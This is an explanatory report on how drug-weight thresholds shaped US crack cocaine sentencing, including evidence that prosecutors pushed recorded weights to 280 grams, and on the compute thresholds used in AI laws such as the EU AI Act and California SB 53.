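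The remaining defendants were, for the most part, not more serious offenders than before, which suggests that prosecutors had not simply dropped the small cases and kept the large ones. Their median drug weight rose only slightly, street-level dealing was still the most common role, and weapons were no more frequent. The number of Black defendants fell by almost half, but their share rose from 78.7 to 83.4 percent. The Act shortened sentences but did not make federal prosecutors much better at finding the "major" and "serious" traffickers Congress had wanted to target in 1986.

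The Commission estimated that 5,984 people sentenced in the three years after the Act, who received 71 months on average, would have received 106 under the old rules. Despite fears about the reform, defendants cooperated with the government as often as before, even though they had less to gain from it, and self-reported crack use continued to decline. Among people aged 18 to 25, it fell from 1.0 percent in 2005 to 0.3 percent in 2013.

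This kind of comparison cannot show how much of the change the Act caused. Crack cases had been falling since 2008, and the Commission lacked the data to check whether state courts had taken over some of them.

Bjerk (2016), in *Mandatory Minimum Policy Reform and the Sentencing of Crack Cocaine Defendants*, tried to separate the Act's effect on sentences from a decline that was already under way. The study covered 11,479 crack cases from the two years before the Act and the two years after it, over which the average sentence fell from 109 months to 93. After accounting for drug weight, criminal record, race, gender and district, Bjerk found that sentences were already falling by about 0.8 months every month. Relative to that trend, the estimated change after the Act was a rise of 1.5 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a fall of 3.8 months to a rise of 6.9.

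A second test supported the same conclusion. The Act changed the minimums only for people with 5 to 28 grams or 50 to 280 grams of crack, yet average sentences fell about as much for most other weights. Bjerk traced the start of the decline to late 2007, when the Commission lowered the crack guidelines and the Supreme Court decided *Kimbrough*.

These tests may understate the Act's effect. For almost a year after it passed, the Justice Department held that the old minimums still applied to crimes committed before then, and courts disagreed about this until June 2012. Bjerk's data end the following month, so courts probably sentenced some defendants in the "after" group under the old thresholds, which would hide part of any sudden drop.

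Bjerk also thought the Act had some effect, because judges who wanted to be more lenient would eventually have run into the old minimums. If defendants in the two affected weight ranges had continued to receive the sentences that similar defendants got in the year before the Act, he estimated, the average crack sentence in 2012 would have been 105 months instead of 88. The 105-month figure is probably too high, since some judges still had room to go lower in 2010. The Commission estimated a larger reduction, partly because it counted only people whom the changes affected and compared their sentences with those under the old guidelines as well as the old minimums.

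The gap in average sentences has since almost closed. The Sentencing Project (2026), which campaigns for shorter sentences, gives averages of 68 months for crack and 64 for powder in fiscal year 2024. As in earlier years, these averages are not adjusted for the weight of drugs each person handled.

### People already in prison

The 2010 Act did not mention crimes committed before it passed. Under an 1871 federal law, reducing a penalty does not affect earlier crimes unless Congress makes that clear. In *Dorsey v. United States* (2012), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that Congress had made it clear enough for people sentenced after August 3, 2010. One of the two defendants, Edward Dorsey, had sold 5.5 grams of crack in 2008, just above the old threshold and far below the new one.

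The decision did not help anyone sentenced before that date. The Commission made its new guidelines retroactive, and courts had shortened 6,880 sentences by December 2014, but they could not go below the old statutory minimums. Someone serving ten years for 60 grams therefore had to finish the term, while a new defendant with the same amount faced a five-year minimum.

Congress took eight years to address this. Section 404 of the First Step Act, which President Trump signed in December 2018, let courts resentence these prisoners as if the 2010 thresholds had been in force at the time, though a judge could still refuse. Reason's *Why prisoners continue to serve sentences that Congress has deemed unjust* (2026) reports that about 4,000 prisoners benefited.

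Section 404 also left out some of the smallest sellers. Tarahrick Terry was serving more than 15 years for 3.9 grams of crack, mainly because earlier convictions made Terry a "career offender" under the sentencing guidelines. The Congressional Research Service's *Crack Cocaine Offenses and the First Step Act of 2018* explains that the 1986 law had a third, lowest tier for small or unspecified amounts, with no mandatory minimum. Section 404 covered only offenses whose statutory penalties the 2010 Act had changed, which excluded this tier. Four senators who had drafted the First Step Act told the Supreme Court that they had meant to help everyone sentenced for crack before 2010, according to the D.C. Office of the Attorney General.

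In *Terry v. United States* (2021), the Court unanimously held that people sentenced under the lowest tier could not seek a new sentence under section 404, because the maximum for that tier was 20 years both before and after the 2010 Act. Someone convicted of dealing 5.1 grams could therefore ask for a new sentence, but someone convicted of dealing 3.9 grams could not. Judges had also been granting some prisoners early release because their sentences were much longer than current law would produce. In *Rutherford v. United States* (May 2026), the Court ruled that judges could not do this on the basis of reforms that Congress had not made retroactive.

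### The ratio in late 2026

The thresholds are still 28 and 280 grams, and the ratio about 18 to 1. Congress has come closest to ending the disparity with the EQUAL Act, which would apply the powder thresholds to both drugs. Princeton SPIA (2024), Princeton's public policy school, reports that the House passed it by 361 votes to 66 in September 2021. Eleven Republican senators co-sponsored it, enough to overcome a filibuster if every Democrat agreed, but the Senate never voted. Senator Charles Grassley instead proposed a ratio of 2.5 to 1, with a lower threshold for powder. Sponsors reintroduced the EQUAL Act in February 2023, and BillTrack50's *S524* (2023) lists the Senate version as dead from January 3, 2025, when that Congress ended.

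For about two years, federal prosecutors had orders to treat crack like powder cocaine, as if the bill had passed. The Department of Justice's *Additional Department Policies Regarding Charging, Pleas, and Sentencing in Drug Cases* (2022), a December memo from Attorney General Merrick Garland, told them to use the powder thresholds when they charged a mandatory minimum for crack and to argue for the powder guidelines at sentencing. A dealer with 30 grams of crack faced a five-year minimum under the statute, but none if prosecutors followed the memo.

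The memo avoided the long wait for a new statute, but it lasted only as long as the people in charge supported it. Senator Cory Booker, who led the EQUAL Act in the Senate, warned in the *Booker Statement on Justice Department Policy Change on Cocaine Sentencing Disparities* that the policy was "not a permanent answer" and would not help people already in prison. Grassley complained that the memo had endangered a compromise in Congress.

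The new administration reversed the policy within weeks. Arnold & Porter's *Trump DOJ Returns to Prior Charging and Sentencing Policy* (2025) describes an interim memo of January 21, 2025, directing prosecutors to pursue the charges with the highest mandatory minimums and guideline ranges. On February 5, Attorney General Pam Bondi confirmed this directive in the Department of Justice's *General Policy Regarding Charging, Plea Negotiations, and Sentencing* (2025) and rescinded the department's January 2023 guidance on crack cases by name. Although the law had not changed, the dealer with 30 grams was again likely to face five years in prison.

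The U.S. Sentencing Commission has continued to reduce its reliance on drug weight. Filter's *Feds Take Small Steps Away From Life Sentences for Street-Level Drug Selling* (2025) reports that amendments in force since November 2025 put less emphasis on quantity and more on a defendant's role. The Commission's *Public Data Briefing* (2026) summarizes its 2026 drug proposals, which concerned methamphetamine and fentanyl.

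Methamphetamine purity shows how a proxy can become unreliable over time. Since 1988, federal law has punished pure methamphetamine more heavily than mixtures, on the theory that a dealer with a purer drug was closer to its source. The Sentencing Project argues that nearly all methamphetamine is now highly pure, so purity no longer indicates a dealer's rank. Methamphetamine defendants received an average sentence of 96 months in 2024, the longest average for any major drug.

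Senators including Durbin, Booker and the Republican Mike Lee introduced the *Smarter Sentencing Act of 2026* (2026) in March, and it went to the Judiciary Committee. Earlier bills of that name would have shortened mandatory terms without changing the trigger weights. Other members want some thresholds to be stricter. *Kennedy introduces bill to punish fentanyl dealers, protect American communities* (2025), from Sen. John Kennedy's office, describes a bill to lower the weights for fentanyl, on the grounds that 400 grams, the current trigger for a ten-year mandatory term, could kill roughly 200,000 people. Chiles made a similar argument about doses of crack in 1986.

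## Who decided how much cocaine counted, and why did cases gather at the line?

In a federal drug case, several people help set the weight that triggers a mandatory minimum, and it often differs from the weight police seized. Undercover agents choose what to buy and how much, and prosecutors choose which other sales to prove. A probation officer, partly in consultation with the prosecutor, writes a total into a report for the judge, who accepts or changes it. Since 2013, if the case goes to trial, a jury has also had to agree that the weight reached the threshold.

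The rules for counting drugs give a good deal of discretion to the people who decide how much cocaine counts. After Congress raised the crack threshold for a ten-year minimum sentence from 50 grams to 280 in 2010, recorded weights clustered just above 280 grams, where there had been almost none before.

### The whole mixture counts

The 1986 Act set its thresholds by the weight of a "mixture or substance containing a detectable amount" of each drug. A dealer who stirs 250 grams of sugar into 250 grams of pure powder cocaine therefore has 500 grams under the Act, enough for the five-year minimum.

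This rule can have an extreme effect in LSD cases. An average dose weighs 0.05 milligrams, too little to sell by itself, so dealers soak the drug into paper, gelatin or sugar cubes. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chapman v. United States* (1991) concerned three men who had sold 1,000 doses on ten sheets of blotter paper. The LSD weighed about 50 milligrams, but with the paper it came to 5.7 grams. The five-year minimum sentence began at 1 gram. The Court held that the paper counted, so the minimum applied.

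The Court relied mainly on the wording of the Act, which set separate, lower thresholds for pure PCP and pure methamphetamine but not for pure LSD, heroin or cocaine. It also pointed to the law's history. A 1984 law had based penalties on the weight of the pure drug, and in 1986 Congress switched to a "market-oriented" approach. Congress wanted severe sentences for retail dealers too, because they keep street markets going even though they handle little of the pure drug.

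The men's lawyers showed what the rule meant for someone who sold 100 doses:

| Form of the 100 doses | Weight | Guideline range in months |
|---|---|---|
| Sugar cubes | 227 g | 188–235 |
| Blotter paper | 1.4 g | 63–78 |
| Gelatin capsules | 0.225 g | 27–33 |
| Pure LSD | 0.005 g | 10–16 |

In dissent, Justice John Paul Stevens called the consequences "bizarre." Someone with five doses on sugar cubes faced at least ten years, while a manufacturer with 19,999 doses of pure LSD faced no mandatory minimum. The majority noted that dealers choose the carrier and could reduce their sentences by picking a light one.

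A petition by the U.S. Department of Justice describes a defendant who pleaded guilty in 1992 to a conspiracy involving 14,200 doses of LSD. The doses weighed 101 grams with the paper, and because the defendant had an earlier drug felony, the judge imposed a 20-year mandatory minimum. At the average dose, the LSD itself would have weighed about 0.7 grams, too little for even the five-year minimum. The Sentencing Commission later changed how its guidelines weigh LSD, but the Department argued that the Commission had no authority to change which weight counted under the statute.

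Counting the whole mixture fits the theory that weight measured a dealer's place in the market, but fits poorly with Senator Chiles's theory that weight measured doses, since a gram of diluted cocaine contains fewer doses than a gram of pure cocaine.

### Estimates and other people's drugs

Courts can also count drugs that nobody weighed. Under the 2015 sentencing guidelines, which Tuttle quotes, judges had to "approximate the quantity" if police had seized nothing, or too little to reflect the scale of the offense. Cooper (2022), in *The Power of Minimum Sentencing*, lists cash, testimony, equipment and how long the dealing lasted among the evidence used for an estimate.

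Small differences in this evidence can double the minimum sentence. If a witness remembers buying 3.5 grams of crack every week for 80 weeks, the total is 280 grams and the seller faces at least ten years. At 79 weeks, the total is 276.5 grams and the minimum is five years. Until 2013, the judge only had to find the higher figure more likely than not.

Prosecutors have even more discretion when they charge a conspiracy, an agreement between two or more people to deal drugs, because a court can sometimes hold each member responsible for the group's total. Suppose five people each sell 60 grams of crack from a shared supply. Charged separately, each faces a five-year minimum. If the court counts all 300 grams against every member, each faces a ten-year minimum. Federal appeals courts disagree about how to count the drugs in a conspiracy, so the minimum depends partly on where the case is tried.

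Cooper combined cases for the major drugs and compared those near the ten-year threshold. Conspiracy charges appeared in about 45 percent of cases somewhat below the threshold and 47 percent of those somewhat above it, but in more than 83 percent of cases exactly at it. This pattern would fit prosecutors using conspiracy charges to reach the threshold. But part of the spike may come from record-keeping, if courts enter the threshold weight whenever a defendant admits to a conspiracy involving at least that much.

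### Agents who asked for crack

Undercover agents could affect the sentence before a prosecutor saw the case. Under the 100-to-1 ratio, a seller with about 57 grams of powder faced no mandatory minimum, but cooking it into crack raised the minimum to ten years.

In *United States v. Shepherd* (1994), a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, an undercover Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) agent named Mark Ross negotiated several purchases from a seller who offered powder each time. In two of the deals, Ross insisted on crack, then waited in his car while someone cooked the powder into crack in a microwave. According to the opinion, Ross had testified in an earlier case that he asked for crack because he knew it brought heavier sentences.

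The trial judge calculated what the sentence would be if all the cocaine had stayed powder. The guideline range was 46 to 57 months, but the defendant would still have to serve the 60-month mandatory minimum for 500 grams of powder. The government appealed. *U.S. v. Shepherd* records that it relied on *United States v. Walls*, a 1995 decision, for the rule that an agent's insistence on crack does not by itself establish "sentencing entrapment," the claim that the government drew someone into a more serious crime than they were inclined to commit.

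Defendants elsewhere had little success with similar arguments. In the First Circuit's *United States v. Sine* (1997), an agent asked a Rhode Island seller to convert powder into crack and helped with the conversion, but the trial judge did not think this called for a lighter sentence. In another case, Gregorio Hinds and a partner sold an undercover officer 58.3 grams of powder and, eight days later, 60.3 grams of crack. Only the crack sale was large enough to trigger a mandatory minimum. Hinds asked the court to leave some of the crack out of the total, but Garland (2003), writing as an appeals judge, rejected his claim.

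The courts' position is defensible. These sellers did agree to supply crack, and judges normally sentence someone for the crime they committed, even if that person would have preferred to commit a lesser one. But Congress meant the quantity and form of the drug to show how serious a dealer was. The form reveals less about the dealer when an agent picks it with the sentencing rules in mind.

### A new cluster at 280 grams

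Tuttle used the threshold's change to 280 grams to test whether recorded weights shifted with it. The study compared 41,253 federal cases from before the change with 9,020 from after it, all involving less than 1,000 grams. It left out about a fifth of cases because the weight was missing or available only as a range.

Before the 2010 change, about 0.5 percent of cases involved between 280 and 290 grams. Afterward the share rose by 3.3 percentage points, to about 3.8 percent, or some 340 people over five years. The 95 percent confidence interval for the increase is about 2.9 to 3.7 points. Ten ounces is 283.5 grams, so some dealers may have handled amounts in this range out of habit, but they would have done so before 2010 too.

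After 2010, defendants in the new cluster, at 280 to 290 grams, received an average sentence of 11.4 years, compared with 9.6 years for those with 270 to 280 grams. Tuttle estimates that the Act still shortened crack sentences overall, but by less than it would have if recorded weights had not changed.

### Did the weights move up or down?

Leniency could produce a cluster of cases just above the line. In *Mandatory Minimums and the Sentencing of Federal Drug Crimes*, Bjerk (2017) examined more than 63,000 cases involving five drugs from fiscal years 2011 and 2012 and found many more defendants just above the thresholds than just below them. Bjerk thought it very unlikely that prosecutors could negotiate a weight upward, and concluded that bargaining had probably brought heavier weights down. If so, a dealer who handled 400 grams might plead guilty to 280, which would leave the mandatory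 minimum unchanged but could lower the guideline range.

Bjerk's premise is plausible for negotiated weights, since few defendants would agree to a higher weight without getting something in return. But a prosecutor can raise the weight without the defendant's agreement, by finding another witness or charging a conspiracy.

The two explanations predict missing mass in different places: above 290 grams if bargaining brought weights down, and below 280 if prosecutors pushed them up. Tuttle found these changes:

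| Recorded weight of crack | Share of cases before the change | Change afterward, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Under 50 g | 52.0% | −2.0 |
| 50–60 g | 7.1% | −0.5 |
| 60–100 g | 12.4% | −0.8 |
| 100–280 g | 19.0% | −1.3 |
| 280–290 g | 0.5% | +3.3 |
| 290–470 g | 4.4% | +0.4 |
| 470–600 g | 2.1% | +0.3 |
| 600–1,000 g | 2.5% | +0.7 |

The share of cases between 50 and 280 grams fell by about 2.7 percentage points, enough to account for 80 percent of the increase at the line. The share above 290 grams did not fall. This supports the view that most of the additional cases at the line came from lower weights.

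The 80 percent figure is much less certain than the existence of the cluster. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 47.5 to 113.8 percent. At the low end, more than half of the extra cases would have come from outside the 50-to-280-gram range. Some may have come from below 50 grams, since a prosecutor who gathers more evidence might increase a small weight substantially.

These are also shares of a shrinking total, since federal crack cases fell by half between 2010 and 2014. If small cases disappeared fastest, the share of heavy cases would have risen, which could have hidden a gap above the line. Tuttle partly addressed this by allowing for longer-term trends in weights and differences between districts. With data from 2004 on, the share of Black and Hispanic defendants above 290 grams fell by 0.3 percentage points, with a confidence interval from a fall of about 1.6 to a rise of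 about 0.9. The share at 280 to 290 grams rose by about 3.1 points, so up to half of that increase could still have come from cases that would otherwise have been above 290 grams.

Plea agreements can't lower the weight in cases that go to trial, so if bargaining caused the cluster, it should be smaller among those cases. Instead, the share of trial cases at 280 to 290 grams rose by 6.7 percentage points, about twice the increase in the full sample, and the share below 280 grams fell by 10.7 points. This is strong evidence that plea bargaining cannot explain the whole cluster. But defendants who think the prosecutor has exaggerated the weight have more reason to go to trial, so prosecutors may have raised weights more often in these cases than in cases overall.

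Prosecutors might also have stopped counting once they reached the threshold, whatever the true amount. In that case, many of the defendants recorded at 280 grams would previously have been recorded at 50, the old threshold. The share at 50 to 60 grams fell by only half a percentage point, too little to explain the new cluster.

Prosecutors seemed to gain little from inflating crack weights, which gave Bjerk another reason to doubt that they were doing it. In 2011 and 2012, crack defendants just above the thresholds did not receive longer sentences than those just below. Defendants just below the ten-year threshold already received an average of 10.7 years, often because of their criminal records.

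Tuttle reproduced this result for the same two years, but found that sentences jumped by about two years at the line over the longer period from 2011 to 2015. The proposed explanation is that later guideline changes made sentences below 280 grams more lenient, so the mandatory minimum made more difference. A comparison right at the line may also understate what prosecutors gained. The average sentence for defendants with 50 to 280 grams was 7.9 years, so moving someone from 120 grams to 280 could add more time than moving someone from 279. A mandatory minimum also gives a prosecutor leverage in plea talks, even if the judge would have imposed a long sentence without it.

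The evidence favors Tuttle's explanation for most of the cluster. Bargaining may still have brought some weights down to the line, and Bjerk did not use the change from 50 to 280 grams to test whether weights moved up or down.

### From seizure to prosecution

The next step was to find at which stage the extra weight appeared. Dealers had no obvious reason to start carrying just over 280 grams. Surveys and seizure records also showed no increase in dealing or in amounts among Black and Hispanic people that would explain the change.

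If police or agents had caused the cluster by arranging larger seizures and purchases, it should also appear in records of the drugs themselves. Tuttle (2022), in *Online Appendix for "Racial Disparities in Federal Sentencing"*, reports that among drugs the DEA obtained, nearly half of them through undercover purchases, the share weighing 280 to 290 grams fell from about 0.10 percent before 2010 to 0.04 percent afterward. A national database of police seizures showed a similar fall. Agents may still have asked for crack or pushed for bigger deals, but they did not cause the cluster by buying or seizing amounts just above the line.

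The cluster could also have appeared because state authorities began sending their heavier cases to federal court. Tuttle checked Florida, where the share of heavy state cases did not change even though the cluster appeared in the state's federal courts. This is weak evidence, because Florida's records lacked a drug weight for about 94 percent of cocaine convictions. The cluster also appeared in cases that only federal agencies had investigated, which is stronger evidence against this explanation.

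The increase first appeared in the case files of federal prosecutors' offices. Among files with a recorded weight, the share at 280 to 290 grams rose from 0.4 to 8.2 percent. More than half of the files had no recorded weight, so the size of the increase is uncertain. If we assume all of those files fell outside the 280 to 290 gram range, the increase is about 2.4 percentage points, which is closer to the increase in the sentencing data.

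Most prosecutors had no cases between 280 and 290 grams. Among those with at least ten drug cases after 2010, Tuttle classed 29.7 percent as "bunching" attorneys because their share of cases in that range was at least as high as the average before 2010. That average was so low that one case was usually enough to qualify. More than half of these attorneys had at least two cases in the range, and more than 30 percent had at least three. Other methods that better accounted for chance and for the kinds of cases each prosecutor handled put the share of bunching attorneys between 22 and 30 percent.

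Each attorney had so few cases that these labels are unreliable for any one person, but the attorneys behaved consistently as a group. Those with many cases at the old 50-gram threshold also had more at the new thresholds of 28 and 280 grams. Prosecutors who had clustered cases at the ten-year line in one district were more likely to do so after moving to another. Their new colleagues then began to do it more often too, and continued after the newcomers left. Judges showed no such pattern across thresholds. Cases are not assigned to prosecutors at random, so specialization could explain part of the difference, but Tuttle found little sign that attorneys who clustered cases handled more complex ones in general.

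### When juries had to decide the weight

If prosecutors were relying on weak evidence to reach 280 grams, a stricter standard of proof should have made the cluster smaller. The Supreme Court made it possible to test this in 2013, when it imposed a stricter standard in a case unrelated to drugs.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Alleyne v. United States* (2013) concerned Allen Alleyne, whose accomplice had robbed a store manager at gunpoint. The jury found that Alleyne had used or carried a gun, an offense with a five-year minimum sentence. It did not find that anyone had brandished the gun, a finding that would have raised the minimum to seven years. The judge decided that someone had more likely than not brandished it, and sentenced Alleyne to seven years.

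In *Alleyne*, the Court ruled five to four that any fact that raises a mandatory minimum is part of the crime, so a jury must find it beyond a reasonable doubt. According to SCOTUSblog, juries had been required since 2000 to find any drug quantity that raised the maximum sentence. But a 2002 decision, which *Alleyne* overruled, had let judges find the facts that raised the minimum. After the ruling, a witness's rough memory of 80 weekly purchases might still persuade a judge that the total had more likely than not reached 280 grams, but a jury could have reasonable doubts.

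Most defendants plead guilty and never face a jury, but the ruling could affect their cases too, because they can bargain harder if the prosecutor might lose an argument about weight at trial.

In prosecutors' files, the share of crack cases at 280 to 290 grams fell from 9.1 percent in 2011–2013 to 6.8 percent in 2014–2016. To separate the ruling's effect from gradual changes, Tuttle compared cases received shortly before and after the decision on June 17, 2013, and made the same comparison around June 17 in other years. Using 130 days on each side, Tuttle estimated a drop specific to 2013 of 15 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a drop of about 33 points to a rise of about 3. The interval just excludes zero with 150 days on each side but includes it with shorter periods.

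Attorney General Eric Holder complicated the comparison that August by telling prosecutors not to charge the weights that trigger mandatory minimums against certain nonviolent defendants with short criminal records. Tuttle gives three reasons to think his policy was not the main cause of the drop. More than two-thirds of the defendants in the cluster had records too long to qualify. The cluster did not grow after Attorney General Jeff Sessions withdrew the policy in May 2017. And the estimate still shows a drop when it covers only the 60 days on each side of the ruling, a period that ends at about the time Holder acted, though this estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect or even an increase.

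A fall in the number of cases at 280 grams after *Alleyne* would also not settle the dispute with Bjerk. Bargaining may have brought some heavier cases down to 280 grams. If the stricter standard of proof made those weights harder to prove too, defense lawyers could have bargained them below the line, which would also have shrunk the cluster. A fall would therefore be better evidence that some weights at the line were hard to prove than that prosecutors had raised them.

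### The racial gap

The meaning of the racial difference in the cluster depends on whether prosecutors were lowering or raising weights. If they were reducing heavier weights, more Black and Hispanic defendants at 280 grams could mean that these defendants received more concessions, but if prosecutors were raising lighter ones, these defendants more often received a heavier penalty.

The share of defendants at 280 to 290 grams rose by 3.4 percentage points among Black and Hispanic defendants and 1.35 points among white defendants. Only 544 of the defendants after 2010 were white, and about nine of them were in that range. To check whether chance could explain the gap, Tuttle ran 500 simulations in which white defendants were as likely as the others to fall in that range. Only six produced a gap as large as the real one.

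The gap is less certain in relative terms. A smaller share of white defendants was in the band to begin with, and their odds of being in it rose about fivefold, compared with about eightfold for Black and Hispanic defendants. In a supplementary analysis, Tuttle found that this relative difference was not statistically significant, probably because so few white defendants were in the band. Widening the band to 280–380 grams made the evidence for a difference somewhat stronger.

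Black and Hispanic defendants do not seem to have simply handled more crack. Before the change, recorded weights between 60 and 280 grams were very similar across racial groups, with no statistically significant difference. Prosecutors then had less to gain by raising weights within that range, so Tuttle treats these figures as a fair guide to what people had actually sold. Police seizures also showed similar amounts for Black and white offenders. The comparison would mislead only if the earlier records understated the amounts that Black and Hispanic defendants handled or overstated those of white defendants.

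The gap also remained among defendants of similar age, education and criminal record, although it was not statistically significant for those with the longest records. In both groups, the share of defendants in the band rose more among those charged with conspiracy. For Black and Hispanic defendants, it rose by about 7.4 points with a conspiracy charge and 0.9 without one. For white defendants, it rose by about 2.9 points with a conspiracy charge and did not rise without one.

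Tuttle then looked for a link with racial hostility, measured by how often people in each state searched Google for a racial slur between 2004 and 2007. In states above the median, the share in the band rose by 3.9 percentage points for Black and Hispanic defendants and 1.6 for white defendants. In the other states, the increases were 2.0 and 0.9 points, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Tuttle considers this suggestive evidence that some prosecutors wanted harsher punishment for Black and Hispanic defendants.

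The evidence for this link is limited. The increase for Black and Hispanic defendants was 1.9 points larger in the more hostile states, a difference that is significant only at the 10 percent level. The searches came from the general public, and nobody measured the views of the prosecutors in these cases. Prosecutors may share local attitudes, since they must live in the district where they work and about half of government lawyers work in the state where they were born. A separate test used the implicit bias scores of lawyers, judges and people in related jobs in each district, and found an effect in the same direction that was not statistically significant. Because prosecutors' files do not record the defendant's race, Tuttle could not directly check whether the attorneys whose cases gathered at the line treated racial groups differently.

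Cooper studied what happened when prosecutors had less to gain, after the First Step Act of 2018 reduced the expected length of mandatory minimum sentences for several drugs. Among the Black and Hispanic defendants for whom clustering declined, more cases appeared just below the line, which suggests that prosecutors had been pushing some of those weights up. But the racial gap narrowed only in parts of the country where the law made it harder to count a whole conspiracy's drugs against each member. Where it was easier, clustering fell for white defendants but did not fall significantly for Black and Hispanic defendants.

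## Which AI laws use compute or parameter thresholds, and what do they trigger?

By December 2026, the European Union, South Korea and three US states had passed laws that impose duties on developers of AI models trained with more than a fixed amount of compute. Developers must meet requirements such as publishing a safety plan, testing the model for serious risks or reporting accidents. None of the laws makes a model illegal for exceeding the threshold.

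| Instrument | Threshold | Compute counted | What follows | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Training, without detailed rules | Reports to the federal government | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23, set in guidelines | Operations that directly update parameters | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | In force since August 2025 |
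| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 | All stages of training, including private synthetic data | Notification, risk assessment, incident reports, cybersecurity | In force since August 2025, with fines since August 2026 |
| California SB 1047 | 10^26 and $100 million in compute costs | Training, with a separate test for fine-tuning | Safety protocol, shutdown capability, audits | Vetoed September 2024 |
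| California SB 53 | 10^26, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Original training and later modifications | Transparency reports, incident reports, safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Safety framework, incident reports, oversight office | Passed, takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Similar to SB 53, plus annual independent audits | Signed July 2026, with duties starting in 2027 and 2028 |
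| South Korea AI Basic Act | 10^26 | Cumulative training compute | Risk assessment and mitigation, incident response | In force since January 2026 |

South Korea's statute leaves the compute threshold to a presidential decree, which sets it at 10^26 operations. Developers of systems above that level must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, and have a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents.

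The US Congress has not passed a compute threshold, so all the American thresholds now in law are state ones. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the federal government has actively opposed state attempts to regulate the most advanced models.

### A 1,000-to-1 ratio in the 2023 order

Executive Order 14110 told companies to report to the federal government if they trained, or planned to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The reports had to cover the company's training plans, its protection of the model against theft and the results of its safety tests. The order also covered computing clusters with a capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running constantly at that speed would reach 10^26 operations in less than 12 days.

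For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA or proteins, the reporting threshold was 10^23 operations, 1,000 times lower than the 10^26 for other models. That ratio is ten times the one between crack and powder cocaine, but crack and powder are forms of the same drug, whereas a protein model and a chatbot learn different things. Most of the operations used to train a 10^26 chatbot go to text unrelated to biology, so a specialized model could plausibly become dangerous in that field with far less compute.

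That argument supports a lower threshold for biological models, but not specifically one 1,000 times lower, and the order included no explanation for that figure. Whether a developer had to report could also depend on the word "primarily." A developer using 5 × 10^25 operations would have had to report if biological sequences made up 51 percent of the training data, but probably not if they made up 49 percent.

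Both of the order's thresholds were to apply only until the Commerce Department defined its own technical conditions. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before the department had finished. A table of threshold regimes in *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists the order as revoked and the EU threshold as in force.

### How the European thresholds work

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and heavier duties on providers whose models pose "systemic risk." A provider is, roughly, whoever develops a model and puts it on the European market under their own name.

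The Act gives no compute figure for the first group. In its guidelines, the European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text prompts into images or video. The provider must keep technical documentation, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of free and open-source models can skip the documentation under certain conditions, unless the model poses systemic risk.

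This lower figure is only an indication of whether a model is general-purpose. A model trained with 10^24 operations that can only transcribe speech exceeds the figure but is not general-purpose. A model below it can also count as general-purpose if it is unusually versatile. The guidelines do not bind providers or courts, although the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them.

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a model poses systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities," and any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have them. This presumption is rebuttable, so it holds unless the provider shows that it is wrong. The EU amended parts of the Act in 2026 but did not change the threshold.

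Suppose a company plans to train a language model with 1.4 × 10^25 operations. It must estimate the total before the main training run begins. Once it knows it will exceed the threshold, it has two weeks to notify the Commission. The notice must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain how the company reached it. A company that expects to stay below the threshold must keep tracking its total, during training and after release, in case later work pushes the model over it.

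The company then has to evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2, 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

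Along with its notice, the company may argue that its model is an exception and doesn't pose systemic risk. Article 52 requires "sufficiently substantiated arguments," and the company has to supply the evidence, such as actual or forecast scores on standard tests. It can't rely on its safeguards, because a model that would be dangerous without them still counts as posing systemic risk. The safeguards do help the company meet the duties that follow.

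The company's duties continue while the Commission considers its arguments. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition. If it accepts them, the duties end when the company receives the decision, but the company must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

The standard for this exception rises as the best models improve. High-impact capabilities are those that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced models, so a model that would have met the definition in 2024 may not meet it today. The compute threshold stays at 10^25 until the Commission changes it, so a company just above it should find the presumption easier to rebut over time. The Commission says it will consider how far a model's compute exceeds the threshold.

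By contrast, the 1988 US drug Act did not let people caught with more than 5 grams of crack rebut the presumption that they were dealing. A first offender who could prove that all of it was for personal use still faced five years in prison.

The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above the threshold. It considers factors such as the model's size, its training data, the number of users, how autonomously it operates and what tools it can use. The provider's duties start when it learns of the decision. It can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only if it has new reasons. Cocaine law had no comparable provision. A judge who thought that someone with 4.9 grams was a major trafficker could give a long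 sentence but could not impose the mandatory minimum.

### Modifying someone else's model

Many companies take an existing model and train it further. To avoid treating every such company as the provider of a new model, the Commission set another threshold. A company generally becomes a provider if its modification uses more than one-third of the compute that went into the original model. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) describes this as a presumption about whether the change is significant, which is still decided case by case.

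If the company cannot find out or estimate how much compute the original model took, the guidelines instead use one-third of the legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^22 operations for an ordinary general-purpose model and 3.3 × 10^24 for one with systemic risk. The new provider of an ordinary model has to document only its own changes, including any new training data. The new provider of a model with systemic risk takes on the full set of duties and must notify the Commission.

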